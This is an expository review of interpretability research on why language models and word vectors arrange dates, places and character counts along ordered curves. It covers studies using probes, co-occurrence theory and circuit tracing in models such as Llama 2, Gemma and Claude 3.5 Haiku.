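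For places, the waves run in two dimensions and the result is a curved sheet. A grid of places keeps its layout in the centre but is distorted at the edges. The slowest waves run along the longest dimension. The United States is wider than it is tall, which may be why longitude came first in Louwerse and Zwaan's maps of it.

### How a probe straightens the curve

A linear probe can recover the position because it can weight the waves differently, as a Fourier series does to build a straight ramp out of sine waves. Adding the third component in the right proportion cancels most of the first component's bend at the ends, and the fifth corrects what remains. The cosine components don't help because they are the same on both sides of the middle.

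Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the error for words on a loop or its higher-dimensional equivalent. If a probe uses the first $r$ principal components and the position has $D$ dimensions, the squared error as a share of the total variance, which is $1 - R^2$, shrinks at least as fast as

$$\varepsilon^2 \sim r^{-1/D}$$

Halving this bound takes twice as many components for a one-dimensional property and four times as many for a map. For a loop, the exact bound is $12/(\pi^2(r-1))$, so ten components guarantee an R² of at least 0.86. The error falls slowly because the probe has to reproduce the drop in month number from 12 to 1 at New Year, and smooth waves approximate sudden drops poorly. An open timeline has no such drop, and its error in the table above falls much faster, from 0.047 with one component to 0.003 with five.

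Real vectors also contain noise. Karkada and colleagues repeatedly trained probes on the word vectors of 60 years between 1900 and 2020 and tested them on the remaining years. The training error fell with the number of components roughly as predicted. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, because the probe could then fit its 60 training years exactly, including the noise. A penalty on large weights, like the one Gurnee and Tegmark used, removed this peak.

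Modell found that release years affected activations along at least five dimensions, even though a year is a single number. The theory explains the extra dimensions by placing years on a curve made of many waves, which occupies as many dimensions as there are waves strong enough to detect.

It also predicts that a simple method should recover the order of years across the whole range. Suppose someone draws a straight line from the vector for the earliest year to the vector for the latest and measures the other years along it. Because inner products match co-occurrences, a year's position on this line is its association with the latest year minus its association with the earliest:

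$$e^{-(1-x)/\sigma} - e^{-(1+x)/\sigma}$$

This rises all the way from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, unlike the first principal component. With $\sigma = 1$, the spacing is somewhat stretched towards the ends, so $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1$ are about a quarter farther apart than $x = 0$ and $x = 0.5$.

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, applied this kind of axis to commercial models that turn whole texts into vectors. They averaged the vectors of the earliest texts in a collection, did the same for the latest, and ranked the remaining texts along the difference between the two averages. For State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, the ranking was fairly close to chronological order. They did not test why this order arises, so the result is consistent with the theory but does not rule out other explanations.

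### Tests on word vectors and language models

Karkada and colleagues computed word vectors from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. They estimated $\sigma$ from the word co-occurrences, not the vectors, and used it to predict the curves that months and years should form. The predicted curves closely resembled those of the word vectors and of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

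The theory's predictions matched the wavenumbers and the relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute sizes. One reason is that the proof assumes a table with no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative. The researchers also had to add a constant to the co-occurrences of years before an exponential would fit them. The comparison with Gemma relies largely on plots, so it is hard to say how much better this theory does than a rival that also predicts an ordered curve.

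Some deviations from the predicted geometry support the theory, because they occur where the symmetry in the text statistics fails. Wikipedia has so many articles about the two world wars that the war years are unusually closely associated, and the curve formed by the word vectors for years has kinks at those years. "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb.

For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues had to compute the eigenvectors numerically because states are not evenly spaced. They assumed that association falls exponentially with the distance between the centres of two states and picked the rate by eye. In word vectors, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as predicted. For Gemma 2 2B, this was true only after they left out the strongest component, which reflected the number of tokens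 in a state's name and so grouped West Virginia with New York and North Dakota.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) independently repeated the test on months and measured how well the predictions fit. They used a much smaller, 17-million-word extract from Wikipedia. A table in which each entry depends only on the number of months between two words accounted for 87 per cent of the variance in the real co-occurrences. The predicted positions of the months in the first four components had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the actual ones, against 0.35 when the researchers shuffled the labels. Static word vectors also carry information about individual places and people, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) uses them to predict places' coordinates and people's years of death.

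### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from months appearing together. They set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which put zeros in all 144 of the months' entries for one another, and then computed new word vectors with 1,000 coordinates. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors came close to the deleted co-occurrences.

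One explanation is that the use of many words varies with the time of year. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. December and January have similar associations with such words, so a system with limited space gives the two months similar vectors even if they never appear together in its training text.

To formalise this, let $t$ be the time of year that a passage is about, and let word $i$ be most common at time $t_i$:

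$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\,\big(1 + g(t - t_i)\big)$$

The function $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If words occur independently of each other once the season is fixed, averaging over the year gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\big(1 + K(t_i - t_j)\big)$$

where $K$ measures how much the two words' seasons overlap. Co-occurrence now depends only on the gap between two words in the calendar, so the symmetry is no longer a separate assumption about months. It holds for every seasonal word. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of such words, whereas deleting 144 entries out of 625 million is a change of fixed size and hardly affects them.

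Compression is essential here. Vectors with as many coordinates as there are words could reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, but vectors with only 1,000 coordinates keep just the strongest patterns in the vocabulary, including the yearly cycle.

Karkada and colleagues also tried the reconstruction with a tiny vocabulary. With all the month pairs still deleted, the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order. The number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not enough. The experiment shows that the circle is robust in word vectors. It does not show whether the circle would be equally robust in a transformer, because the researchers changed a table of counts and did not train a language model on text with the same pairs removed.

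The result also suggests how a model could order people by birth year without any text that compares them. Each name would only need to appear among words tied to a period, just as months appear among seasonal words. Latent semantic analysis could relate Memphis to Nashville for the same reason.

### From word pairs to next-token prediction

Language models learn to predict the next token from everything before it, so pairwise counts are only part of what they learn. There is some evidence that they learn simple statistics first. *Context Staircase* (2026) tracks the starting vectors of tokens in a 0.7-billion-parameter transformer as it trains on 36 billion tokens. Early in training, the similarity of two tokens' vectors depends mostly on which tokens tend to follow each one. Richer statistics of the context influence the vectors later. However, researchers usually read birth years and latitudes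 from activations in the middle layers, not from these starting vectors.

Du, He and Su (2026), in *Uncovering Symmetry Transfer in Large Language Models via Layer-Peeled Optimization*, study the output end of the model. They consider questions such as when a project will finish if it starts on Saturday, where the answer might be Sunday with a probability of 50 per cent, Monday with 30 and Tuesday with 20. If changing the starting day shifts all these probabilities by the same number of days, the target probabilities have a cyclic symmetry. Du and colleagues let the final activations and output vectors take any values within a limit on their total size, and look for those that best predict the targets. They prove that the inner product of two days' vectors must then depend only on the number of days between them. The output vectors of Mistral 7B roughly follow this pattern.

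This extends the argument from co-occurrence to the objective that language models are trained on, but it establishes less about shape. Seven vectors at equal distances from one another would also satisfy the condition, without forming a circle or having any order. Du and colleagues show that equal spacing is the best solution when the words are interchangeable, as when different people are equally likely to name red, green or blue as their favourite colour. The vectors form a circle only if the probabilities vary with distance in the right way.

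Storan and colleagues extend the theory of word vectors to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, the eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. They come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on. The first group consists of the point's three coordinates, and the one along the polar axis ranks places by latitude. The later groups bend the surface.

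They tested this on stars and other objects in the night sky, which earlier work had found that language models represent on a sphere. In five of seven models, the main components of the activations fell into the predicted groups. They also computed word vectors from four old astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total. The positions recovered from these vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.55 with the true ones, which is about as accurate as the theory allows for so little text. The night sky is a favourable case, because towns cluster on land and people write about them by country, so their co-occurrences presumably follow distance less closely than those of stars.

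### Where the theory may not reach

The proofs concern word vectors, which are the same in every context, whereas activations change with the prompt. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B bare month names, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. When they put each name in a sentence about the month of the year, the distortion faded as the activations passed through the model. Tiblias and colleagues found that dates formed a circle for one question and clusters for another, which is harder to explain this way. The co-occurrences in the training text were the same for both questions, so they can't explain the difference on their own.

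A model can build an ordered curve from the prompt alone. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution and recorded the activation at the commas between them. As the average of the numbers rose from 300 to 700, the activation moved along a smooth curve. A comma has no numeric value, and how often it co-occurs with other tokens in the training text doesn't depend on the list in the prompt. The order must therefore come from what the model computes from the preceding numbers, although the vectors of those numbers may supply some of it.

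People's names raise a different problem. The words in the successful tests are mostly names for times and places, and their position is the main thing that distinguishes them from one another. Two people differ in profession, nationality and much else besides age. Karkada and colleagues analyse a version of their model in which each word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, their effects multiply:

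$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j \times F_{\text{time}} \times F_{\text{attributes}}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the waves for time end up at right angles to the directions for the attributes. A model could then store birth year and profession separately. The result depends on every combination of time and attribute being available, which isn't true of real people. There were no film actors in 1700, for example, so the directions for time and profession would overlap.

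Translation symmetry can also fail because writers pay more attention to some places than to others. Louwerse and Zwaan found that the *Los Angeles Times* gave a less accurate map of the West, and a more accurate map of the East, than the two New York papers did. A newspaper apparently mentions cities in its own region for many reasons besides their location.

It is unclear whether the symmetry holds for population and elevation. Articles about a small town are more likely to mention the nearest city than another town of the same size on a different continent. Writers do mention more populous places more often, but $M^\star$ removes this difference in frequency. If every writer mentioned Houston twice as often in the same contexts, both $P_{ij}$ and $P_iP_j$ would double and their ratio would stay the same.

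Heinzerling and Inui's scores fit this expectation only in part, since their regressions did badly on elevation but fairly well on population. Either property might still leave a trace in text through associated words, as in the explanation based on seasonal words. Places of similar size may share words such as "village" or "metropolis", and "ski" and "beach" are clues to height as well as to season. Such words could separate large places from small ones without producing an evenly spaced scale. Karkada and colleagues tested only times and places, but their assumption is easy to check for other properties. For population, one could measure whether the co-occurrence of two towns falls steadily as the ratio of their populations grows, controlling for the geographic distance between them.

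## The view that computation shapes the geometry

A model has to track some numbers that never appear in its training text. For example, to predict where a line will end in an old email with lines of at most 72 characters, a model needs to estimate how many characters the line already contains. Because no word in the text represents this count, the model can't learn the order of the counts from word co-occurrences and has to compute the count itself.

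On this view, models arrange a quantity so that later layers can use it easily. The argument is mainly about why a model would bend a number line through several dimensions when a straight one could hold the same values.

### What a bend makes readable

The blocks in a language model begin by taking weighted sums of an activation's coordinates. Modell and colleagues therefore suggest, as a working hypothesis, that models arrange a property so that weighted sums can recover many different functions of it. Their example is a number $z$ between 0 and 1, encoded as a vector of length 1. If the model needs only $z$ itself, a shallow arc in two dimensions is enough, such as

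$$\phi(z) = \left(\sqrt{1 - z^2/4},\ z/2\right)$$

Doubling the second coordinate returns $z$, and the first only keeps the length at 1. To make $z^2$ and $z^3$ available as well, the curve can use two more dimensions:

$$\phi(z) = \left(b(z),\ z/2,\ z^2/2,\ z^3/2\right)$$

Here $b(z)$ again keeps the length at 1.

| $z$ | Arc | Curve in four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
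| 0.5 | (0.97, 0.25) | (0.96, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625) |
| 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

Doubling the third coordinate of the longer curve gives $z^2$. Weighted sums of the last three coordinates also give functions such as $4z - 4z^2$, which is 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle. A later layer could use this function to detect values near the middle, which it can't do with a sum that only rises with $z$. In the general version, a curve through $p + 2$ dimensions gives every polynomial up to degree $p$ in the same way.

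The arc contains some information about $z^2$, because its first coordinate is close to $1 - z^2/8$. Subtracting that coordinate from 1 and multiplying by 8 gives 0.25 at $z = 0.5$ and 1.07 at $z = 1$. But multiplying by 8 also magnifies noise, so an error of 0.05 in the coordinate becomes an error of 0.4 in $z^2$, compared with 0.1 on the longer curve. For $z^2$, the extra dimensions therefore mostly improve reliability. But a function with a narrow peak, such as one that is high for a single decade out of seven, cannot be read from the arc even without noise.

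Functions of this kind seem to be available in Llama 2 7B, since Modell could roughly separate decades of release in its activations. He applied the same method to places in the United States, recombining the 32 most predictable functions of location, and many of the resulting functions picked out individual states. A later layer could therefore estimate whether a place is in a particular state without first working out its latitude and longitude, though the result does not show that any layer uses this information.

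### Distance along the curve

If models bend number lines, the straight-line distance between two activations may be a poor measure of the difference between their values. Modell and colleagues show when the distance along the curve is a good measure. Their first assumption, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a continuous one-to-one map $\phi$ takes each value to a vector of length 1. This keeps values in order along the curve.

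Their second assumption is that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance $d$ between them:

$$\cos\big(\phi(z), \phi(z')\big) = g(d^2), \qquad g'(0) < 0$$

The condition on $g'(0)$ means that similarity falls as values move apart. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since a value has a similarity of 1 with itself, $g(d^2)$ is about $1 + g'(0)d^2$ for small $d$, so

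$$\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(z') \rVert^2 \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2$$

A small step along the curve is therefore $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as the corresponding step in value. Adding up many small steps gives the theorem that length along the curve is proportional to the difference in value, however the curve bends.

Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the part of each activation that concerns years. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route through the links. The years were almost perfectly in order along this route.

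The spacing was uneven, though, with recent years further apart. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, because GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the gap between 1989 and 1999 is 4.6 times the gap between 1900 and 1910. Distances along the curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances on the scale. They chose the scale after finding that the ordinary calendar didn't fit, so a stronger test would use models with other release dates. The ordinary calendar did fit well for days of the year in one of OpenAI's text embedding models, with a correlation of 0.97.

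A model might space recent years widely because it has to distinguish 1998 from 1999 more often than 1908 from 1909, or because writers use recent years in more distinct contexts. The GPT-2 experiment can't separate these explanations, since it measures only the shape of the curve. Showing that a model computes with a curve requires tracing the computation.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

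Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They studied how it predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. In one prompt, each line holds at most 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50, the next word is "tin", which fits.

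To get this right, the model has to estimate the length of the current line, the maximum width and the length of the word it is about to write. It can't read any of these directly from the tokens, which it receives as arbitrary ID numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the model's activations. A linear probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. But when they averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a line, and it took six principal components to account for 95 per cent of the variance. The researchers had started with one-dimensional regression probes and made little progress.

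Gurnee and colleagues found the curve with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can cover several layers at once. Ten of its features responded to the character count, each over a limited range. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. At most counts two features were active, and the balance between them indicated the position. Mixtures of neighbouring features closely reproduced all 150 averages. The ranges were wider at higher counts, so the model's estimate is less precise late in a long line. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons in the brain that fire when an animal is in a particular spot.

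### Turning one curve against another

To detect the end of a line, the model has to compare the count at the current token with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens. It makes this comparison in attention heads, the units that make up an attention block. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and an earlier token's activation by another matrix to get a key. The larger the inner product of the query and key, the more information the head takes from the earlier token.

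If the model stored the count $i$ and the width $k$ as single numbers, the inner product would be proportional to $ik$. For any given width, this simply rises with the count and has no peak near the limit. A circle solves the problem. Suppose that each character takes up 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 sits at 84 degrees. The head's matrices can rotate the query by 10 degrees, which makes the inner product

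$$\cos(2i + 10 - 2k)$$

with the angle in degrees. This is highest when $i = k - 5$, five characters before the limit, and the same rotation works for every width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do something very similar. They compared the directions of probes trained on character counts with those of probes trained on line widths. In the raw activations, each count was most similar to the width of the same size, but the cosine similarity was at most about 0.25. When they multiplied the directions by one head's query and key matrices, the highest similarities were close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no pattern.

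A single head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but Claude uses several, each with a different offset and most sensitive over a different range, and their sum distinguishes all the distances that matter. Late in the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in directions almost at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. When the researchers applied such a boundary to real text, the true line break scored higher in 91 per cent of random pairings of a true line break with a token that had no break after it.

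### Why a circle is not enough

A single circle allows this comparison but separates nearby values only weakly. In the example with 2 degrees per character, missing the best match by 15 characters lowers the inner product only from 1 to 0.87. Suppose the model adds a second circle with 4 degrees per character and a third with 6, then rescales the vector to length 1. The curve now spans six dimensions.

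| Characters from the best match | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| 38 | 0.24 | −0.44 |
| 64 | −0.62 | 0.02 |

The three circles give a much sharper peak. They also make the similarity fall below zero and then recover, an effect that signal engineers call ringing. Gurnee and colleagues observed ringing in Claude's count vectors and attribute it to compression. If each count resembled only its neighbours, the vectors would need many dimensions, and squeezing them into a few causes ringing. Ringing doesn't favour this account over the one based on co-occurrences, because that account also keeps only the strongest waves in a table of similarities.

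The other argument against a straight line is that it limits how well the model can distinguish neighboring values. Before each block, the model rescales the activation to a standard length, so values differ mainly in direction. Suppose that a count $c$ has the vector $(1, 0.1c)$. The directions for 1 and 2 are 5.6 degrees apart, but those for 149 and 150 are less than 0.03 degrees apart. The directions of all points on a straight line fit within a half-turn, so with 150 counts, neighboring counts can't be more than 1.2 degrees apart on average. A curve that winds through more dimensions can be much longer, which leaves more room between neighboring counts. For the same counts, the curve made of three circles is 2.2 times as long as the single circle.

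Individual heads can't produce this curvature alone. In Claude's first layer, the output of each important head lies almost on a straight line, and only the sum of these outputs is curved. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the two layers reach 0.97. The model thus builds the curve as it processes text, using the lengths of tokens and their distance from the last line break.

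### Changing the count

To test whether Claude uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first set the activation's components in the curve's subspace to zero. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and changed little elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size.

In a finer test, they took the "aluminum" prompt and, at the last two tokens in three early layers, subtracted the average activation for its true count and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the swap to the six dimensions of the curve. A similar swap for the number of characters remaining also changed the prediction.

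The researchers then used what they had learned to interfere with the model's prediction. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", a marker in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting it into the prompt drew the heads' attention away from the line breaks and disrupted the prediction, although the line was no longer than before. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code.

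These experiments show that Claude uses the subspace, but they don't test whether the curvature is necessary. Zeroing the subspace destroys the order and the curvature together, and swapping averages moves the model from one point on the curve to another. The case for curvature depends on the arguments about comparison and resolution, and on the heads whose matrices rotate one curve to align with another. Even so, researchers have far less evidence that models use the geometry of most other properties.

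### Open models and other kinds of position

Outside researchers can't inspect Claude's activations, so replication has to use open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the work on 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. Linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. In every model except GPT-2, three principal components explained at least 93.9 per cent of the variance in the average activations for each count. The researchers did no interventions and describe the probe results as correlational. Every line had the same maximum width, so the count nearly determines how many characters remain, and probing can't establish which of the two a model represents.

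GPT-2 models had weak geometry and also performed poorly, predicting at most 20 per cent of line breaks correctly. Geometry and performance were less closely related in other models. Two small models from the Pythia family had similar probe scores, 0.74 and 0.72, but the first predicted 36 per cent of line breaks correctly and the second 64 per cent, so a count that a probe can read is evidently not enough for a model to predict line breaks well.

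In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) tested whether the same geometry appears for other ordered quantities. They examined how Qwen3 4B and two sizes of Gemma 2 represent bracket nesting depth, Python indentation, table position and the order of magnitude of numbers. They averaged the activations for each value, then counted how many principal components it took to cover 90 per cent of the variance between the averages.

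| Quantity | Best probe score on new examples | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Table column | 98–100% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that clean one-dimensional curves appear where a model can get the value from the token itself, as they believe it can for brackets and table columns. Magnitude was decodable, but the averages for different magnitudes followed no clear order. In the two Gemma models, they also examined the 20 sparse autoencoder features that varied most with magnitude, and none rose or fell steadily with it in any layer they checked.

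The bracket result is weaker than it appears in the table. In the Gemma 2 2B layer for which similarities are shown, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical average activations, and only depth 0 stood apart. One component can account for most of the variance by separating "no brackets" from "some brackets", even if the activations don't form a curve that tracks the count. The proposed explanation is also doubtful, since an opening bracket looks the same at every depth and the model needs information from earlier brackets to compute how many are still open.

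Several of the probes overfitted. The probes for brackets were right on at least 99 per cent of training examples but only 53 to 57 per cent of new ones, where guessing would be right 9 per cent of the time. The probes for magnitude had a training R² above 0.93 in all three models, but in deeper layers of Gemma 2 9B their R² on new examples was negative.

Bassi and Tomar also looked for heads that twist the geometry, and found much more distortion in Qwen than in Gemma for indentation and magnitude. Qwen's most distorting heads kept the values roughly in order for indentation but not for magnitude. But the measure is not well suited to finding what Claude does, because it compares the distances between values before and after applying the head's query matrix. A pure rotation leaves these distances unchanged, so a head that perfectly rotated one curve to match another would score zero.

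Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced the part of an activation that lay in the three leading directions with the same part from an example with a different value. For indentation in Gemma 2 2B, the probe's accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 43 per cent, while replacing random directions made almost no difference. This shows that the information is concentrated in those directions. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model's output depends on those directions, because they measured the effect on a probe, not on the text the model would produce.

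### Why an unused property would be in order

Some evidence suggests that models use curves for ordinary concepts too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving an activation smoothly between the average positions of concepts such as the days of the week changes a model's behaviour. Modell altered Llama 2's activations for the titles of songs, films and books by adding vectors that traced his curve of release years. This made the model more likely to give a year close to the target year. He did not compare this with moving along a straight line, so the curvature may not have been necessary.

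Usefulness for computation can't be the only reason values are in order. Months and years also fall in order in static word vectors, even though no later layer computes anything from those vectors.

An ordered encoding isn't automatically more useful either. If each year had its own direction at right angles to the rest, a weighted sum could compute any function of the year, even one that changes abruptly from one year to the next. Order helps when space is limited and the functions the model needs change gradually, because neighbouring values can then have similar vectors with little loss of accuracy. Character counts meet this condition, since a line with 41 characters and one with 42 nearly always require the same decision. Catalogue numbers assigned arbitrarily to museum objects do not meet it, so this view gives no reason to expect a model to arrange the objects along a curve by number.

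Birth years may meet this condition too, because they are useful for more than recall. In a biography, the model has to estimate the likelihood of words such as "telegraph", "jazz" and "website", which each belong mainly to certain periods. Predicting such a word from a birth year means computing a function that is high over part of the range of years, and a bent number line makes this easy.

If so, the explanations from computation and from text statistics partly overlap. How word use varies over time determines which functions of a birth year are worth computing, and limited space makes an ordered curve a good way to compute them. This remains a conjecture for people's names, because nobody has traced such a computation for them, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

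To test how much use matters, researchers could train two models on the same prose, one with fixed-width lines and one with the line breaks removed, and then give both models wrapped text. If only the first developed a curve for the character count, the need to predict line breaks would be the likely cause. GPT-2's poor results are consistent with this explanation, and the T-Tech researchers suspect that its training data contained too little text in the right format. However, GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

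## Whether probes find positions or only countries and centuries

Most of the explanations so far assume that models arrange places and dates in order. The best-known evidence is the world map that Gurnee and Tegmark recovered from Llama 2. But a probe trained on latitudes and longitudes learns geography from those labels as well as from the activations. In principle, it could produce a good map even if the activations encoded only which country each place is in.

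### Maps and timelines from Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six sets of names. Three cover places in the world, the contiguous United States and New York City. The other three cover historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They trained ridge probes to predict the coordinates or date for each name. The table gives the probes' R² on names not used to train them, 60 per cent of the way through the model's layers.

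| Names | Number | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

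The scores rise with model size in every dataset. The New York dataset scores lowest, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its schools, churches and housing projects are obscure. They also tried nonlinear probes, small networks with 256 hidden units, which raised R² by at most 0.02 and sometimes lowered it. They take this as strong evidence that the models encode the information linearly. Asking the model for a place's coordinates made little difference to the scores, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name reduced them.

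### How a probe could draw the map itself

Gurnee and Tegmark raise the main objection themselves. Suppose that a model has a separate direction $v_c$ for each country $c$, at right angles to all the others, and that a place's activation $x$ has a component of 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the rest. These directions contain no information about where the countries are. A probe can supply it by giving each direction a weight equal to the latitude of that country's centre, $\phi_c$:

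$$\hat{\phi}(x) = x \cdot \sum_c \phi_c v_c = \phi_{\text{country of } x}$$

A predictor given only each place's country would put every French town on the same spot in the middle of France, but its output would still look like a map of the world. In *World Properties without World Models*, the psychologist Elan Barenholtz calculates that such a predictor would reach an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 model. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset even include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", so the region is already in the text.

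If a model encoded only which country each place is in, a researcher could swap the coordinate labels of whole countries, giving every French town a Peruvian latitude, and the probe would fit the false map as well as the true one. Controls that shuffle the places one by one would not reveal this problem.

A probe that needs only a few PLS components could still be relying on country labels. If all countries had equally many places, the first PLS component would weight each country's direction by how far north or south of the average the country lies, and that component alone would be enough to recover each country's latitude. PCA is more informative because it chooses components without using latitude. Two hundred equally strong country directions would share the variance equally, so a dozen components would recover only about 6 per cent of the variation in latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark's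 PCA results suggest that the leading components encode the order of places, which counts against equally strong, unrelated country labels. The results don't rule out labels for larger regions, since a direction for Africa, shared by dozens of countries, would account for more variance than a direction for one country.

### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

To test the objection, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe without any places from one country, tested it on that country, and repeated this for every other country. They did the same with US states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. If each country had its own unrelated direction, the probe would have no useful weight for the missing country and would place its towns near the average position of the rest.

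They scored the results by proximity error, the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to the true point than the prediction for the name itself. A perfect prediction scores 0 and random guessing 0.5. Beating 0.5 is fairly easy, since always guessing the middle of an evenly filled timeline scores about 0.38. These are the errors for Llama 2 70B:

| Names | Block left out | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
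|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data makes almost no difference to its error, so centuries can't be unrelated labels. The activations for people who died in the 1500s must share something with those for people who died in the 1400s and 1600s. Leaving out a country more than doubles the error, although the error stays well below chance level. Leaving out a New York borough brings the error close to chance level.

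When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the countries left out of the probe's training data, the probe had put them in roughly the right relative positions but not the right absolute ones. They call this "weak evidence" that the probe extracts features the model has learned, and suggest that the probe memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees. They acknowledge that the model might instead have a hierarchy of labels that cross national borders. If it had a direction for the Nordic countries, for example, a probe trained without Norwegian towns would still put them near Sweden and Finland.

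Another test left out whole types of entity, such as all the natural landmarks, when training the probe. The error on the world dataset rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and lakes don't have separate latitude scales. But lakes are in countries too, so the probe could be reading either country labels or positions.

Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture lies between the two readings. They suggest that a model represents each place as a mixture of the nearest reference points, at several levels of detail. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overlapping features for character counts work in a similar way. If regions overlap and a place or date can belong to several of them to different degrees, those degrees give it a position. The remaining question is how fine the detail is and whether activations vary smoothly within a country or century.

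### The same probes on word vectors

Gurnee and Tegmark discounted most earlier work on word vectors because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz responded by testing word vectors on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists of world places and historical figures, with the same split into training and test names. He replaced each activation with the average of the static word vectors for the words in the name. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on the type of word vector.

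Averaging word vectors gives two places with the same name the same vector. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. Training adjusts this vector to predict which words appear around links to the article and which other articles it is linked with. The next table covers only the names that have such a vector, which are 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the people. Every method does better on these names. For places, the table gives R² for latitude and then longitude.

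| Method | R² for places | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText word vectors, averaged | 0.59, 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec article vectors | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

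The article vectors match Pythia's R² on places, and Barenholtz finds no reliable difference between them and Llama 2 on year of death. He also found that the vectors of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" resemble those of eastern places, while the vectors of American universities such as Purdue resemble those of western places. Together, these words help a probe estimate longitude even though none of them specifies one.

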